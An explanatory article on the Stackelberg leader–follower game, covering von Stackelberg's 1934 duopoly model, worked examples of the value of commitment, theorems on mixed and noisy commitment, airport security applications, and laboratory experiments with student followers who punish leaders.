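# The Stackelberg leader–follower game and the value of committing first

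## The 1934 duopoly model and the gain from moving first

A Stackelberg game is a model in which two players choose one after the other. The leader makes a choice that it cannot take back, and the follower sees that choice and then picks whatever is best for itself. The model is named after the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg (1905–1946), who studied duopolies, markets with only two sellers, in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht*, published in Vienna in 1934 and in English as *Market Structure and Equilibrium* in 2011. Economists and computer scientists have since applied the same structure to quite different problems, such as protecting a site against an attacker who can study the defences before striking.

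The model is best known for the idea that a player can profit from commitment, which means making a choice irrevocable before the other player chooses. The leader's gain is fairly easy to calculate once everyone knows who leads. It is harder to determine what happens when both players want to lead, and this question troubled Stackelberg.

### A market with two sellers

Suppose two firms sell the same good. The price is 30 minus the total number of units they produce, and each unit costs 6 to make. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂ units, firm 1 earns 30 − q₁ − q₂ − 6 on each unit, so its profit is (24 − q₁ − q₂) × q₁. Firm 2's profit is (24 − q₁ − q₂) × q₂.

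If firm 1 knows what firm 2 will produce, it can work out its best response, the output that earns it the most profit. Its profit rises with its own output up to a point and then falls, because each extra unit lowers the price of all the others. Setting the derivative of profit with respect to q₁, 24 − q₂ − 2q₁, to zero gives q₁ = 12 − q₂/2. Firm 1's best response therefore falls by half a unit for every extra unit firm 2 produces.

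When both firms choose at the same time, neither can react to the other's choice. The natural prediction is a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is a best response to the others'. In this model, both firms' output must satisfy q = 12 − q/2, so each produces 8 units. The price is 14 and each firm earns 8 × 8 = 64. Economists call this the Cournot outcome, after Augustin Cournot, who analysed the problem in 1838.

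If firm 1 sets its output first and firm 2 observes it, firm 2 will produce 12 − q₁/2, and firm 1 knows this. Total output is therefore 12 + q₁/2, the price is 18 − q₁/2, and the leader's profit is (12 − q₁/2) × q₁, which is largest at q₁ = 12. In this Stackelberg outcome, the follower produces 6, the price is 12, and the profits are 72 for the leader and 36 for the follower.

The follower's retreat accounts for all of the leader's gain, as a few of the leader's options make plain:

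| Leader's output | Follower's best response | Leader's profit | Follower's profit | Leader's profit if the rival stayed at 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 10 | 7 | 70 | 49 | 60 |
| 12 | 6 | 72 | 36 | 48 |
| 14 | 5 | 70 | 25 | 28 |
| 16 | 4 | 64 | 16 | 0 |

Producing more than 8 would lower the leader's profit if the rival stayed at 8. But because the rival cuts its output in response, each extra unit lowers the price by only half as much, and any output between 8 and 16 earns the leader more than the Cournot profit.

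The value of commitment is 8, the amount by which the leader's profit exceeds what it would have earned in simultaneous play. The first-mover advantage is 36, the difference between the leader's profit and the follower's. Most of that difference arises because the follower earns 28 less than it would have in simultaneous play. The two firms together earn 108 instead of 128, and buyers pay 12 instead of 14.

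### Why the leader must be unable to revise its choice

The leader produces 12, but its best response to the follower's 6 is 9, which would bring it 81. So once the follower has settled on 6, the leader would like to cut back.

If the leader could revise its output, it would lose its advantage. A follower that expected the leader to cut its output to 9 would produce 7.5, the leader would then want to produce 8.25, and further adjustments would bring both firms to 8, where the leader gains nothing from moving first. The leader earns 72 only because the follower believes it will keep its output at 12, and an announcement alone gives the follower no reason to believe that. According to work from the 1970s by Michael Spence and Avinash Dixit, which Wako and Ohta cite in *Bowley Duopoly under Vertical Relations*, a firm that wants to lead has to invest irrevocably, by accumulating stock or building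 a plant. The follower must also be able to see the investment, because otherwise it cannot respond to it and the firms are back in the simultaneous game.

The follower could counter by announcing that it will produce 8 no matter what. A leader that believed this would do best to produce 8 as well. But if the leader ignores the threat and commits to 12, the follower earns 32 by producing 8 and 36 by producing 6, so carrying out the threat costs it 4. Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring that each player's plan remain a best response at every point the game could reach, a condition called subgame perfect equilibrium. Eric Maskin, a Nobel laureate in economics, credits von Stackelberg with anticipating this concept by many years. Still, the follower gives up only 4 to take 24 away from the leader, and experimenters have since run this same market in the laboratory to see what people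 in the follower's place do.

### What Stackelberg himself argued

Wako and Ohta, citing a 1992 book by Robert Gibbons, describe the textbook version of the model, in which the rules of the game make one firm move first. In Stackelberg's own model, the firms differ in their behaviour. One firm takes its rival's output as given and adapts to it, which he called the position of dependence. The other knows that its rival adapts and sets its own output to exploit this, which he called the position of independence. The German verb he used for the adapting firm, *sich richten*, means roughly to take one's bearings from something. The economist Wassily Leontief translated it as "to follow" in a 1936 review. Von Stackelberg's translators preferred "to orientate oneself", which is clumsier but closer to the German.

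The difference matters because a firm can change its behaviour, but not its place in a fixed order of moves. *Conjectural Variations with Fewer Apologies* (Hollway, 1995) reproduces Leontief's summary of three cases. If both firms adapt, the result is Cournot's. If one adapts and the other exploits this, the result is the leader–follower arrangement. If both try to exploit the other, each wrongly expects the other to follow.

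Stackelberg thought the leader–follower arrangement could not last. The follower earns less than the leader, so neither firm will accept the follower's role for good. In the passage that Wako and Ohta quote, the firm that first gave in "will make a new attempt to regain market dominance", and both firms are then trying to lead again. The follower's motive is clear in the numerical example, where it earns 36, which is half of what the leader earns and little more than half of what it would earn if neither firm led.

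Stackelberg called the case in which both firms try to lead a Bowley duopoly. The English economist Arthur Bowley had written in 1924 that each producer's output depends on what it thinks the other is likely to do. Stackelberg took this to mean that each firm treats the other's output as a function of its own, and in a passage Hollway gives in translation, he remarks that both functions obviously cannot hold at once. The label is slightly unfair to Bowley, who had not predicted a fight for leadership, but some oscillation around a particular price unless the two producers combined.

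With the numbers above, both firms produce 12, each expecting the other to produce 6. Total output is 24 and the price falls to 6, the cost of a unit, so each firm makes no profit instead of the 72 it expected.

Leontief accepted Stackelberg's reason why firms keep ending up in this fight, that neither behaves as the other expects, but thought he had overlooked an improbable case in which each firm leads on the basis of an expectation that turns out to be right. *On Stackelberg's oligopoly theory* (Heertje, 1996) concludes instead that firms in a game played over time will arrive at the Cournot outcome. Stackelberg's argument also has an internal difficulty. A follower facing an irrevocable output of 12 earns 36 by giving way and nothing by matching it, so it has a reason to renew the fight only if the leader can revise its output. Stackelberg's duopolists can change their behaviour from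 one period to the next, but the modern leader cannot, so his conclusion about instability does not carry over to the modern game without some account of how the roles could be contested again.

Wako and Ohta try to show that a Bowley duopoly, in which both firms try to lead, can be stable. They add a manufacturer that supplies both firms, now retailers, and pays them rebates to make up for the profit they lose when both try to lead. With a price of 30 minus output and a production cost of 6, their formulas give the manufacturer 144 before rebates when both retailers try to lead, and 108 when one leads and the other follows. Raising every retailer to a leader's profit of 18 costs 36 in the first case and 9 in the second, so the manufacturer keeps 108 or 99 and prefers that both try to lead. As evidence they cite price wars in Japanese frozen food and beer retailing, where the brewer Asahi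 reportedly gave retailers rebates of 7 to 9 percent of sales. Rebates and thin margins fit the model, but they would fit ordinary price competition too. The retailers in the model also accept the outcome only because a third party pays them to, which suggests that stability is hard to achieve without such payments.

### From unstable markets to economic policy

For Stackelberg the duopoly was the central example of a wider class of markets. The English translation calls them "unstable"; his own word, as a note in the chapter *Landmark History of Economic Thought* records, was *gleichgewichtslos*, literally "without equilibrium". He concluded that such markets were a matter for the state. The book's closing chapter, *Market Structure and Economic Policy*, moves from the importance of unstable markets in the real economy to the safeguarding of equilibrium as a task of policy, and ends with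 a theoretical model of fascist corporative markets. (The corporations of Fascist Italy were bodies under state supervision that brought together the employers and workers of an industry.)

Stackelberg's work on duopoly was connected to his politics. According to a biography by Fonseca, he joined the Nazi party in 1931 and the SS in 1933, though he later grew disillusioned and moved towards the market-minded economists of the Freiburg School. Konow (1994), in *The Political Economy of Heinrich von Stackelberg*, describes him as defending fascist economic policy with neoclassical analysis, the same kind of reasoning about individual firms and prices that other economists used to defend free markets. Hollard (2000), in *La théorie de Stackelberg*, adds that he appealed openly to Italian writers and political institutions.

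The policy conclusion, a corporative state, does not follow from the duopoly model, and Stackelberg himself gave one of the reasons. He begins the closing chapter by admitting that real businesspeople do not calculate as his theory assumes. They are more or less unaware of the difference between the leader and follower positions, and customs such as a "fair price" or a decent wage produce something like an equilibrium where the theory implies instability. If custom can steady a market, the lack of an equilibrium in the model is a weak argument for a corporative state.

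### Commit or wait

Stackelberg's account leaves open how often two firms would actually collide. One way to get a number is to treat the attempt to lead as a move in a game of its own. Before any production, each firm decides either to commit to 12 or to wait, without knowing what the other has decided. A firm that waits then sees whether its rival has committed. If the rival has, it produces 6. If both have waited, they choose their outputs simultaneously and produce 8 each. In the table, firm 1's profit comes first:

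| | Firm 2 commits to 12 | Firm 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 commits to 12** | 0, 0 | 72, 36 |
| **Firm 1 waits** | 36, 72 | 64, 64 |

This is a game of Chicken, in which each player wants to stand firm while the other yields, and the worst outcome for both is that neither yields. The name comes from a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, both die. Here, a firm does best if it commits while its rival waits (72), next best if both wait (64), worse if it waits while its rival commits (36), and worst if both commit.

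The game has two pure-strategy equilibria. In each, one firm commits and the other waits, and neither would gain by switching. Because the firms are identical, there is no basis within the game for deciding which should lead. Without a custom or signal to settle this, the equilibrium that treats them alike is in mixed strategies, where each firm chooses at random with fixed probabilities.

If the rival commits with probability p, committing yields 72(1 − p) on average and waiting yields 36p + 64(1 − p). A firm is willing to randomise only when the two are equal, which happens at p = 2/11, or about 18 percent. The probability is low because, compared with waiting, a firm that commits gains only 8 if the rival waits but loses 36 if the rival also commits.

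Both firms commit with probability 4/121, or about 3 percent. Exactly one commits about 30 percent of the time, and neither does in the remaining 67 percent of cases. Each firm's expected profit is 72 × 9/11, or about 58.9, which is less than the 64 each would earn if neither could commit. About 2.1 of this 5.1 shortfall comes from cases in which both commit. The other 3 or so comes from cases in which only one does, because the leader and follower then earn an average of 54.

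Committing to a smaller output does not help the firms. If each firm can commit to 10, they earn 40 each when both commit, while a lone leader earns 70 and its follower 49. Because the firms lose less when both commit, each commits with probability 2/5, and both do so 16 percent of the time. Each firm's expected profit is 58, slightly lower than with the larger commitment.

These figures assume that neither firm sees the other's choice before making its own. If one firm could visibly commit to an output of 12 even a moment before the other decided, the other would settle for a profit of 36, and the first would earn 72 without the risk that both produce 12. Each firm therefore has a reason to hurry, and some writers on AI expect advanced agents to race to commit first in the same way.

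## What theory proves about committing first

Game theorists have generalised Stackelberg's duopoly to any two-player game. Let x be the leader's strategy, b(x) the follower's best response, and u(x, y) the leader's payoff when the follower plays y. The leader chooses the x that maximises u(x, b(x)). The leader therefore accounts for how the follower's strategy changes with x, whereas a player in a Nash equilibrium maximises its payoff taking the other player's strategy as fixed.

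Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, illustrates the gain with a game small enough to solve by hand. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and the leader's payoff comes first:

| | Follower plays L | Follower plays R |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Leader plays D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

In simultaneous play, U gives the leader 1 more than D whatever the follower does. The follower therefore expects U and plays L, and each player gets 1. If the leader can commit to D and show the follower that it has, the follower's best response is R and the leader gets 2. As in the duopoly, an announcement alone would not work, because the leader would still gain 1 by switching to U.

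### Committing to a set of odds

The leader can earn even more by committing to a mixed strategy. Suppose it commits to a device that picks D with probability p, and the follower knows p but not what the device has picked. L then gives the follower 1 − p on average and R gives it p, so the follower prefers R when p is above one half. Against R the leader earns 3(1 − p) + 2p, or 3 − p, on average, so it wants the lowest p that still makes the follower choose R. At p = 0.51 the leader earns 2.49, and as p falls towards one half its payoff approaches 2.5. The follower's payoff drops from 1 to just over 0.5.

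All of this depends on the follower acting before it learns what the device picked. If the follower knew, it would answer U with L and D with R, and the leader would earn a weighted average of 1 and 2, which is no better than committing to D outright.

A leader who can commit to odds in this way never loses by it. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that the leader's possible payoffs, taken as a set, are at least as high as its payoffs in the Nash equilibria of the simultaneous game. The leader can always commit to its strategy from the Nash equilibrium it prefers. The follower's part of that equilibrium is still a best response, so the leader can still get its equilibrium payoff, and another commitment may give it a higher one.

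A follower that was randomising in the equilibrium must have had several best responses, and once it sees the commitment it could choose the one that is worst for the leader. Most work in this field assumes that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favour. In almost all games the leader does not need this assumption, because it can adjust its probabilities very slightly to make the action it wants strictly better for the follower, as the choice of 0.51 over 0.50 does above. In the exceptional games where no adjustment works, the leader's payoff can fall anywhere within an interval, though von Stengel and Zamir showed that this interval still compares well with the corresponding one for Nash equilibria.

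Their theorem also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately tells each player its own, and neither player gains by disobeying. Conitzer explains why a leader who commits does at least as well as in any of these equilibria. The leader's best correlated equilibrium maximises its payoff subject to the requirements that the follower is willing to obey and that the leader is too. Its best commitment solves the same problem without the requirement on the leader, who is bound by the commitment whether or not it would gain by deviating. Dropping a requirement cannot lower the maximum, so the leader does at least as well by committing.

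### Why the best mixture is fragile

If the leader in Conitzer's game plays each of its two strategies with probability one half, the follower is indifferent between L and R. The leader earns 2.5 if the follower chooses R and 0.5 if it chooses L. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call such a commitment unstable, meaning that the follower has another best response that would leave the leader worse off. They proved that if the payoffs of a finite game are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single best commitment, which is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable.

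In Conitzer's game, the instability arises because the leader gains by moving probability from D to U as long as the follower strictly prefers R. The leader stops only when the follower is indifferent and any further shift would change the follower's choice.

The same reasoning explains an earlier theorem in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (Leonardos and Melolidakis, 2018). If the leader's best commitment is a pure strategy, and the follower strictly prefers its response, then the leader cannot gain by shifting any probability to another action. The leader's action must therefore already be a best response to the follower's, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. In such games, the best commitment improves on every Nash equilibrium only if it is mixed. The theorem does not apply to Stackelberg's game, where output varies continuously and the follower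 reacts to even the smallest cut, so the leader there gains by committing to exactly 12 units.

The leader can make its commitment safer by accepting a lower payoff. If it commits to D with probability 0.6 instead of 0.51, it earns 2.4, and the follower prefers R by 0.2 instead of 0.02. Each further 0.1 of margin lowers the leader's payoff by 0.05. The best margin depends on how carefully the follower calculates, which is not part of the game's description. Bulinski and colleagues recommend methods that assume the follower may pick any response close to its best, including the one that hurts the leader most. They also showed that the harm is seldom negligible when the follower breaks a tie against the leader. If the leader's payoffs are drawn uniformly from −W to W, the chance that the best commitment is mixed and the harm is no more than Δ is at most proportional to Δ/W. Games in which one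 player's gain is always the other's loss are an exception, because all of the follower's best responses give the leader the same payoff.

### Computing the best commitment

The leader can find the best mixture by solving one linear program (a maximisation in which the objective and all the constraints are linear) for each of the follower's actions. Each program finds the odds that give the leader the highest expected payoff while keeping that action a best response for the follower. The leader then uses the best of these solutions. In Conitzer's game, the program for L gives the leader 1 and the program for R gives it 2.5. Computers solve even large linear programs quickly, whereas Conitzer notes that no comparably fast method was known for finding a Nash equilibrium.

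This has made the theory usable by police. *Using Game Theory for Los Angeles Airport Security* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2009) describes ARMOR, a program in use since August 2007 that randomises the vehicle checkpoints on the roads into the airport and the routes of dog patrols inside its terminals. An attacker who watches for weeks may learn how often the police guard each road, but not where they will be tomorrow. Similar systems have scheduled air marshals, US Coast Guard patrols and fare inspections. Conitzer reports that in a broad class of these security games, the defender's best commitment is also a Nash equilibrium strategy, so the defender need not know whether anyone is watching its patrols.

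### What a leader loses without full commitment

The guarantee disappears if the leader can commit only to a definite action. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins a penny from the other if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. A player who commits to heads loses every time. If both players instead choose at random and at the same time, that player breaks even on average, as would a leader who could commit to a fair coin toss and keep the result hidden.

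A leader may also be able to commit only in part, by ruling out some of its options and choosing among the rest later. In the duopoly, a leader that binds itself to produce at least 12 units does as well as one that binds itself to exactly 12, because it would later want only to cut output, which the promise forbids. A promise to produce at least 10 leads to an output of 10 and a profit of 70. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, proved more generally that if the leader's possible commitments divide its options into adjoining ranges, its payoff lies between the Cournot and Stackelberg levels. When the options are grouped in less orderly ways, however, partial commitment can leave the leader with less than its worst payoff from simultaneous play with no commitment.

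### When the follower earns more than the leader

The value of commitment is easy to confuse with the first-mover advantage in Stackelberg's market, but when firms compete on price, a firm can gain from committing first and still earn less than the firm that follows. Suppose two firms with no costs sell similar but not identical goods, and each sells 12 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If they set prices simultaneously, each charges 4 and earns 32.

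If firm 1 commits to a price p₁ first, firm 2's best response is 3 + p₁/4. Firm 1's profit is then p₁ × (15 − 1.75p₁), which it maximizes by charging about 4.29. Firm 2 follows by charging about 4.07. The leader earns about 32.1 and the follower about 33.2.

| Market | Each firm, simultaneous play | Leader | Follower | Value of commitment | First-mover advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms choose output | 64 | 72 | 36 | 8 | 36 |
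| Firms choose price | 32 | 32.1 | 33.2 | 0.1 | −1.0 |

The value of commitment is positive in both markets, but in the price market the first-mover advantage is negative. When a leader expands its output, the follower cuts its own. When a leader raises its price, the follower also raises its price, which helps both firms, but stays slightly below the leader and takes some of its customers. In the price market, each firm therefore prefers having a leader to moving simultaneously, but would rather follow than lead.

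Von Stengel (2010), in *Follower payoffs in symmetric duopoly games*, found that the follower in certain symmetric games earns either more than the leader or less than it would in simultaneous play. The result holds when the players have identical positions, the simultaneous game has a single symmetric equilibrium, and a player who keeps responding optimally always gains, or always loses, as the rival's choice rises. Two such players therefore have a reason to fight for the lead only when following is worse than simultaneous play. Commitment can have positive value without giving them this reason, as in the price market.

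### When the follower cannot see clearly

The results so far assume that the follower sees the leader's commitment exactly. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) concludes that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the leader's advantage. More precisely, if the follower always has a single best response, the noisy game has the same pure-strategy equilibria as the simultaneous game.

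In the duopoly, suppose there were an equilibrium in which the leader produces 12 and the follower 6, and any report of the leader's output might be mistaken. The follower expects 12, so if it receives a report of 9, it concludes that the report is wrong and still produces 6. The leader could then cut its output to 9 without changing the follower's output and earn 81 instead of 72, so 12 and 6 cannot be an equilibrium. The only pair of outputs that can be is 8 and 8.

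Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ignoring mixed strategies. When the noise is small, the games Bagwell studied also have a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, give formulas for this equilibrium in a game with the same structure as Conitzer's, and the formulas also hold in Conitzer's game. If the follower's signal is wrong with probability ε, the leader plays D with probability 1 − ε and U with probability ε. A follower who receives the signal "D" plays R. For a follower who receives "U", it is equally likely that the leader played U and that the signal is wrong. This follower is therefore indifferent between its two actions, and it plays R with probability (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

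With 1 percent noise, the leader plays D 99 percent of the time and earns about 1.99, compared with 2 when the follower sees the leader's move perfectly and 1 in simultaneous play. With 10 percent noise, the leader still earns about 1.88. The leader sustains the equilibrium by occasionally playing U, which gives the follower a reason to pay attention to the signal.

The reply shows only that the leader's gain can survive, because the equilibrium in which the leader plays U and earns 1 also exists, as does another mixed equilibrium near it. Van Damme and Hurkens also proposed a theory for choosing among equilibria, which picks the one close to the Stackelberg outcome. *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger, 1996) extends the weaker claim, that the gain can survive, to games with many players. It shows that, except in special cases, a game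 with small noise has an equilibrium close to at least one subgame perfect outcome of the game without noise.

A related difficulty arises if the follower can see the leader's move perfectly but has to pay a small fee to look. A follower who already knows what the leader will do has no reason to pay, but if the follower doesn't look, the leader has no reason to keep to its commitment. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that such a fee removes the value of commitment in many standard games, including the quantity and price markets above. It also shows that the value returns if players sometimes make mistakes.

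Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, trace these negative results to the assumption that the follower is completely certain of the leader's choice before observing it. They think this almost never holds in practice, since people have doubts about each other's preferences and rationality. In one of their examples, each player earns 6 in simultaneous play, while a leader earns 7 and its follower 2. The follower sees the leader's move perfectly with some probability and otherwise sees nothing, and the leader does not know which. The Stackelberg outcome is a pure-strategy equilibrium as long as the follower sees the move at least three quarters of the time. A one-in-four chance that the follower sees nothing can therefore undermine commitment less than a 1 percent chance that it misreads the move, because a follower that sees the move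 perfectly has no reason to dismiss it as an error. Their argument is persuasive, but it depends on how certain real followers are, which has to be tested by experiment.

### What makes a commitment credible

A leader also needs a way to bind itself. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would then cost him $22,000, more than the house is worth to him, so he can truthfully say he won't go above $16,000. If the seller can see the bet, the seller's only choices are to accept $16,000 or keep the house.

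Schelling knew this could fail. The seller might keep the house out of spite, or offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. A contract therefore binds only if the people who could cancel it are hard to reach or don't want to cancel it. Schelling's other devices remove the negotiator's authority to concede. A buyer's agent may have instructions from a board that cannot meet again for months, or a government may negotiate under a law that its legislature won't have time to change.

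A firm usually commits by spending money in advance. Suppose the leader in the duopoly can prepay the whole cost of 6 per unit for 12 units. Producing those units then costs it nothing more, so its best response to the follower's 6 units rises from 9 to 12, and it no longer gains by cutting back. If it can prepay only half the cost, the largest output it can credibly commit to is 10, which earns it 70 instead of 72. The right investment depends on how firms compete. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer cite work showing that firms have a reason to overinvest in cutting their costs when they compete on output, so as to look aggressive, and to underinvest when they compete on price.

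Even a binding and visible commitment fails if the other side has already made one. Schelling imagined a society where everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. A buyer there gets a house for $16,000 by saying "$16,000, cross my heart", unless the seller has already said "$19,000, cross my heart". If they bargain by letter, and each letter binds its writer on signing, both may sign before either letter arrives, and there is no sale. Someone known to be out of reach has an advantage, because no message can deter him from committing.

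The theorems about the leader's gain apply only when the follower is still free to choose its best response, because that is how they define the follower.

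## Experiments with people and with language models

Every calculation of the leader's gain so far assumes that the follower will maximize its own profit. Experimenters have tested this assumption on students, often using Stackelberg's market model, and researchers have recently begun to have language models play related games.

### Followers who do not give way

In 2001 the economists Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Hans-Theo Normann published an experiment that used the same duopoly as the worked example. Hildenbrand (2010) describes the design in *Cournot or Stackelberg Competition?*. In seven sessions of ten rounds each, 134 students played the firms and read their profits from a table. In some sessions both students in a pair chose at the same time, while in others one chose first and the other saw that choice before responding. The experimenters either drew new pairs at random every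 round or kept the same pairs throughout.

With random pairs, students who chose at the same time produced 8.07 units on average, almost exactly the 8 that theory predicts. For the sequential market, a companion paper, *To commit or not to commit* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999), reports that leaders produced 10.19 units on average, below the predicted 12, and followers produced 8.32, above the predicted 6.

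The followers could read the table, and when a leader produced 7 units or fewer, their average answer was very close to the best response. Above 7, they produced over a unit more than the best response, and in fixed pairs they even raised their output when the leader raised its own. With random pairs, the average outputs would earn a leader about 56 and a follower about 46, both less than the 64 each would get from simultaneous play. The most profitable output for a leader facing these followers was 8.3 or 7.4 units, depending on how the experimenters formed the pairs. Both are close to the Cournot output of 8, so the option of committing to 12 had no value to the leader.

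The experimenters explain their results by inequality aversion, a willingness to give up money to avoid earning less than someone else. Suppose a follower counts each unit of profit by which the leader is ahead as a loss of half a unit. If the leader commits to 12, producing 6 is worth 36 minus half of 36, or 18, to the follower. Producing 8 is worth 32 minus half of 16, or 24, the most the follower can get. A leader who knows it faces such a follower does best to produce 8.

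This explains the followers' behavior better than that of the leaders, who produced well over 8. The leaders may have been gambling, since a leader cannot tell which kind of follower it faces. Producing 10 earns 70 from a follower who cares only about profit and about 53 from a resentful one, so on average it beats the safe 64 from producing 8 only if fewer than about 36 percent of followers are resentful. If the leaders were gambling on this, they underestimated the share of resentful followers.

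### Letting either firm lead

The experimenters in that study assigned the roles of leader and follower. In a game that the economists Hamilton and Slutsky proposed in 1990, the firms choose for themselves whether to try to lead. Each firm can commit to any output in the first of two periods or wait for the second. This extends the earlier choice between committing to 12 and waiting.

The game has three pure-strategy subgame-perfect equilibria. Either firm can commit to 12 while the other waits, or both can commit to 8. Hamilton and Slutsky excluded the last one because committing to 8 is never better than waiting and is sometimes worse. If the rival waits, the firm earns 64 either way. If the rival commits, waiting lets the firm choose its best response, which may not be 8. They therefore predicted that one firm would lead and the other follow, though their theory does not determine which.

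Huck and colleagues tested this on 30 students in three groups of ten. The students played 30 rounds with randomly drawn partners and could produce any whole number of units from 3 to 15. Restricting output to whole numbers adds a mixed equilibrium, in which each firm commits to 10 units with probability 2/5 and otherwise waits. In this equilibrium, exactly one firm would lead 48 percent of the time, and both would try to lead 16 percent of the time.

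Neither prediction was close to the results. Of the 445 plays on record, only 24, or 5.4 percent, ended with one firm committing to 10 or 12 and the other giving its best response. In another 43, one firm committed to 10 or 12 and the other produced more than its best response. Both firms committed to 10 or 12 in 21 plays, or 4.7 percent. The Cournot outcome was the most common of those the experimenters could classify, with 64 plays, but more than two fifths of all plays fitted none of their categories.

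Students did commit, in 61 percent of their choices, but only one commitment in ten was to 12. Their average earnings suggest why. The table also gives the results of a simpler version with three possible outputs:

| First-period choice | Average profit, outputs 3 to 15 | Average profit, outputs 6, 8 or 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Commit to 6 | 55.0 | 59.3 |
| Commit to 8 | 59.4 | 61.3 |
| Commit to 10 | 52.2 | not available |
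| Commit to 12 | 32.5 | 51.8 |
| Wait | 53.5 | 62.6 |

Followers punished leaders more as the experiment went on, even though this reduced their own profits. In the first 15 rounds, they cut their output by about 0.15 units for each extra unit the leader produced, whereas theory predicts a cut of half a unit. In the last 15, they raised it by 0.44 units. On that trend, a follower facing 12 units produces almost 10, which leaves the leader with a profit of about 25 instead of 72 and the follower with about 21 instead of 36. One student who nearly always waited copied the leader's output in every round but one, which guarantees equal profits. Another began by committing to 12, met resistance, and committed only to 8 over the last ten rounds.

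Followers may have meant some of this punishment to make leaders less aggressive in later rounds, since each student in a group of ten met each of the others about three times in 30 rounds. The experiment cannot separate that motive from a plain dislike of earning less than the leader.

The simpler version, which 40 other students played for ten rounds, was meant to rule out confusion over a large payoff table. Stackelberg outcomes were just as rare, at 10 of 200 plays, while 45 percent ended in the Cournot outcome. In 27 plays, one student led alone with an output of 12. The follower gave way and produced 6 in ten of these plays, 8 in fourteen, and 12 in three, which left both firms with no profit. Followers again punished leaders more often as they gained experience, producing more than 6 in 6 of 12 cases in the first five rounds and 11 of 15 in the last five.

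This version has the mixed equilibrium from the commit-or-wait game, in which each firm commits to 12 about 18 percent of the time. The students committed to 12 in 38 of 400 choices, or 9.5 percent, and no two of them ever did so against each other. At that rate, chance would produce only about two such clashes in 200 plays, so their absence is weak evidence that people avoid them. Students who committed to 12 faced a greater risk from followers than from rival leaders.

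*A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game* (Carvalho and Santos-Pinto, 2013) explains players' behaviour by limited reasoning. In the model, players differ in how many steps ahead they think, and each supposes that the others think less far. For realistic depths of reasoning, the model rules out Stackelberg equilibria and produces many Cournot outcomes, along with first movers who commit to quantities between 8 and 12. The paper also combines the model with random mistakes, which players make more often when a mistake lowers their payoff only slightly. Limited foresight is a plausible explanation for leaders, who have to guess what followers will do, but less so for followers, who only have to read one row of a table. Mistakes should also have become rarer with practice.

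Another suspicion was that the firms were too alike to settle which should lead. According to Hildenbrand, the economist Miguel Fonseca and colleagues (2005) gave one firm a unit cost of 6 and the other a unit cost of 8. In theory, the low-cost firm should then lead, because committing is less risky for it. The low-cost firm led in 31 percent of rounds and the high-cost firm in 18 percent. Firms of either type that committed produced only about their Cournot output.

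In a 2006 experiment, firms first announced when they would produce, then chose their outputs in the announced order. Since neither firm wants to follow, both should choose the first period. When pairs were matched at random, both did so 55 percent of the time. This shortfall is harder to explain by failed coordination or resentment, because the predicted outcome is unique and gives both firms the same profit.

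### Where leaders get their way

When firms compete on price, followers behave much closer to theory. In an experiment by Kübler and Müller (2002), which Hildenbrand also describes, 120 students set prices for similar but not identical goods. Theory predicted that in simultaneous play each firm would charge 4 and earn 53. In sequential play, it predicted that the leader would charge 6 and earn 58, while the follower would charge 5 and earn 68. When students were paired at random, the median prices of the last five rounds matched these predictions. The follower earns more than the leader in this market, so it has no reason for resentment.

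Leaders also did well in an experiment on noisy observation. Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's result, that slight noise eliminates the leader's advantage in pure strategies, in a game where each player had two actions. The leader earned 4.80 German marks and the follower 2.40 in the Stackelberg outcome, compared with 3.20 and 4.80 in the simultaneous-play equilibrium. The leader hid their choice in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips from an urn. The number determined whether the experimenters wrote the true choice or the other one on the envelope for the follower to read. In the main sessions, 20 pairs played five rounds at each level of noise, and no one met the same partner twice. In an extra session, 11 pairs played ten rounds.

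| Chance of a false signal | Rounds | Leaders choosing the Stackelberg action, first round | Last round | Plays ending in the Stackelberg outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 69% |
| 1% | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 74% |
| 10% | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 47% |
| 10% | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 61% |

At 10 percent noise, most leaders avoided the Stackelberg action at first but chose it once they had more experience. Bagwell's argument requires followers to dismiss a surprising signal as an error, but these followers mostly believed the signal. When the envelope showed the Stackelberg action, they acted against it in only 16 of 212 cases, or 7.5 percent, compared with 10.4 percent without noise. Leaders' last-round choices are compatible with the mixed equilibrium that van Damme and Hurkens defended, in which leaders choose the Stackelberg action 99 or 90 percent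 of the time, but the test is weak because one session had only 20 leaders and the other had 11. In their 2000 article, Huck and Müller likewise found no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

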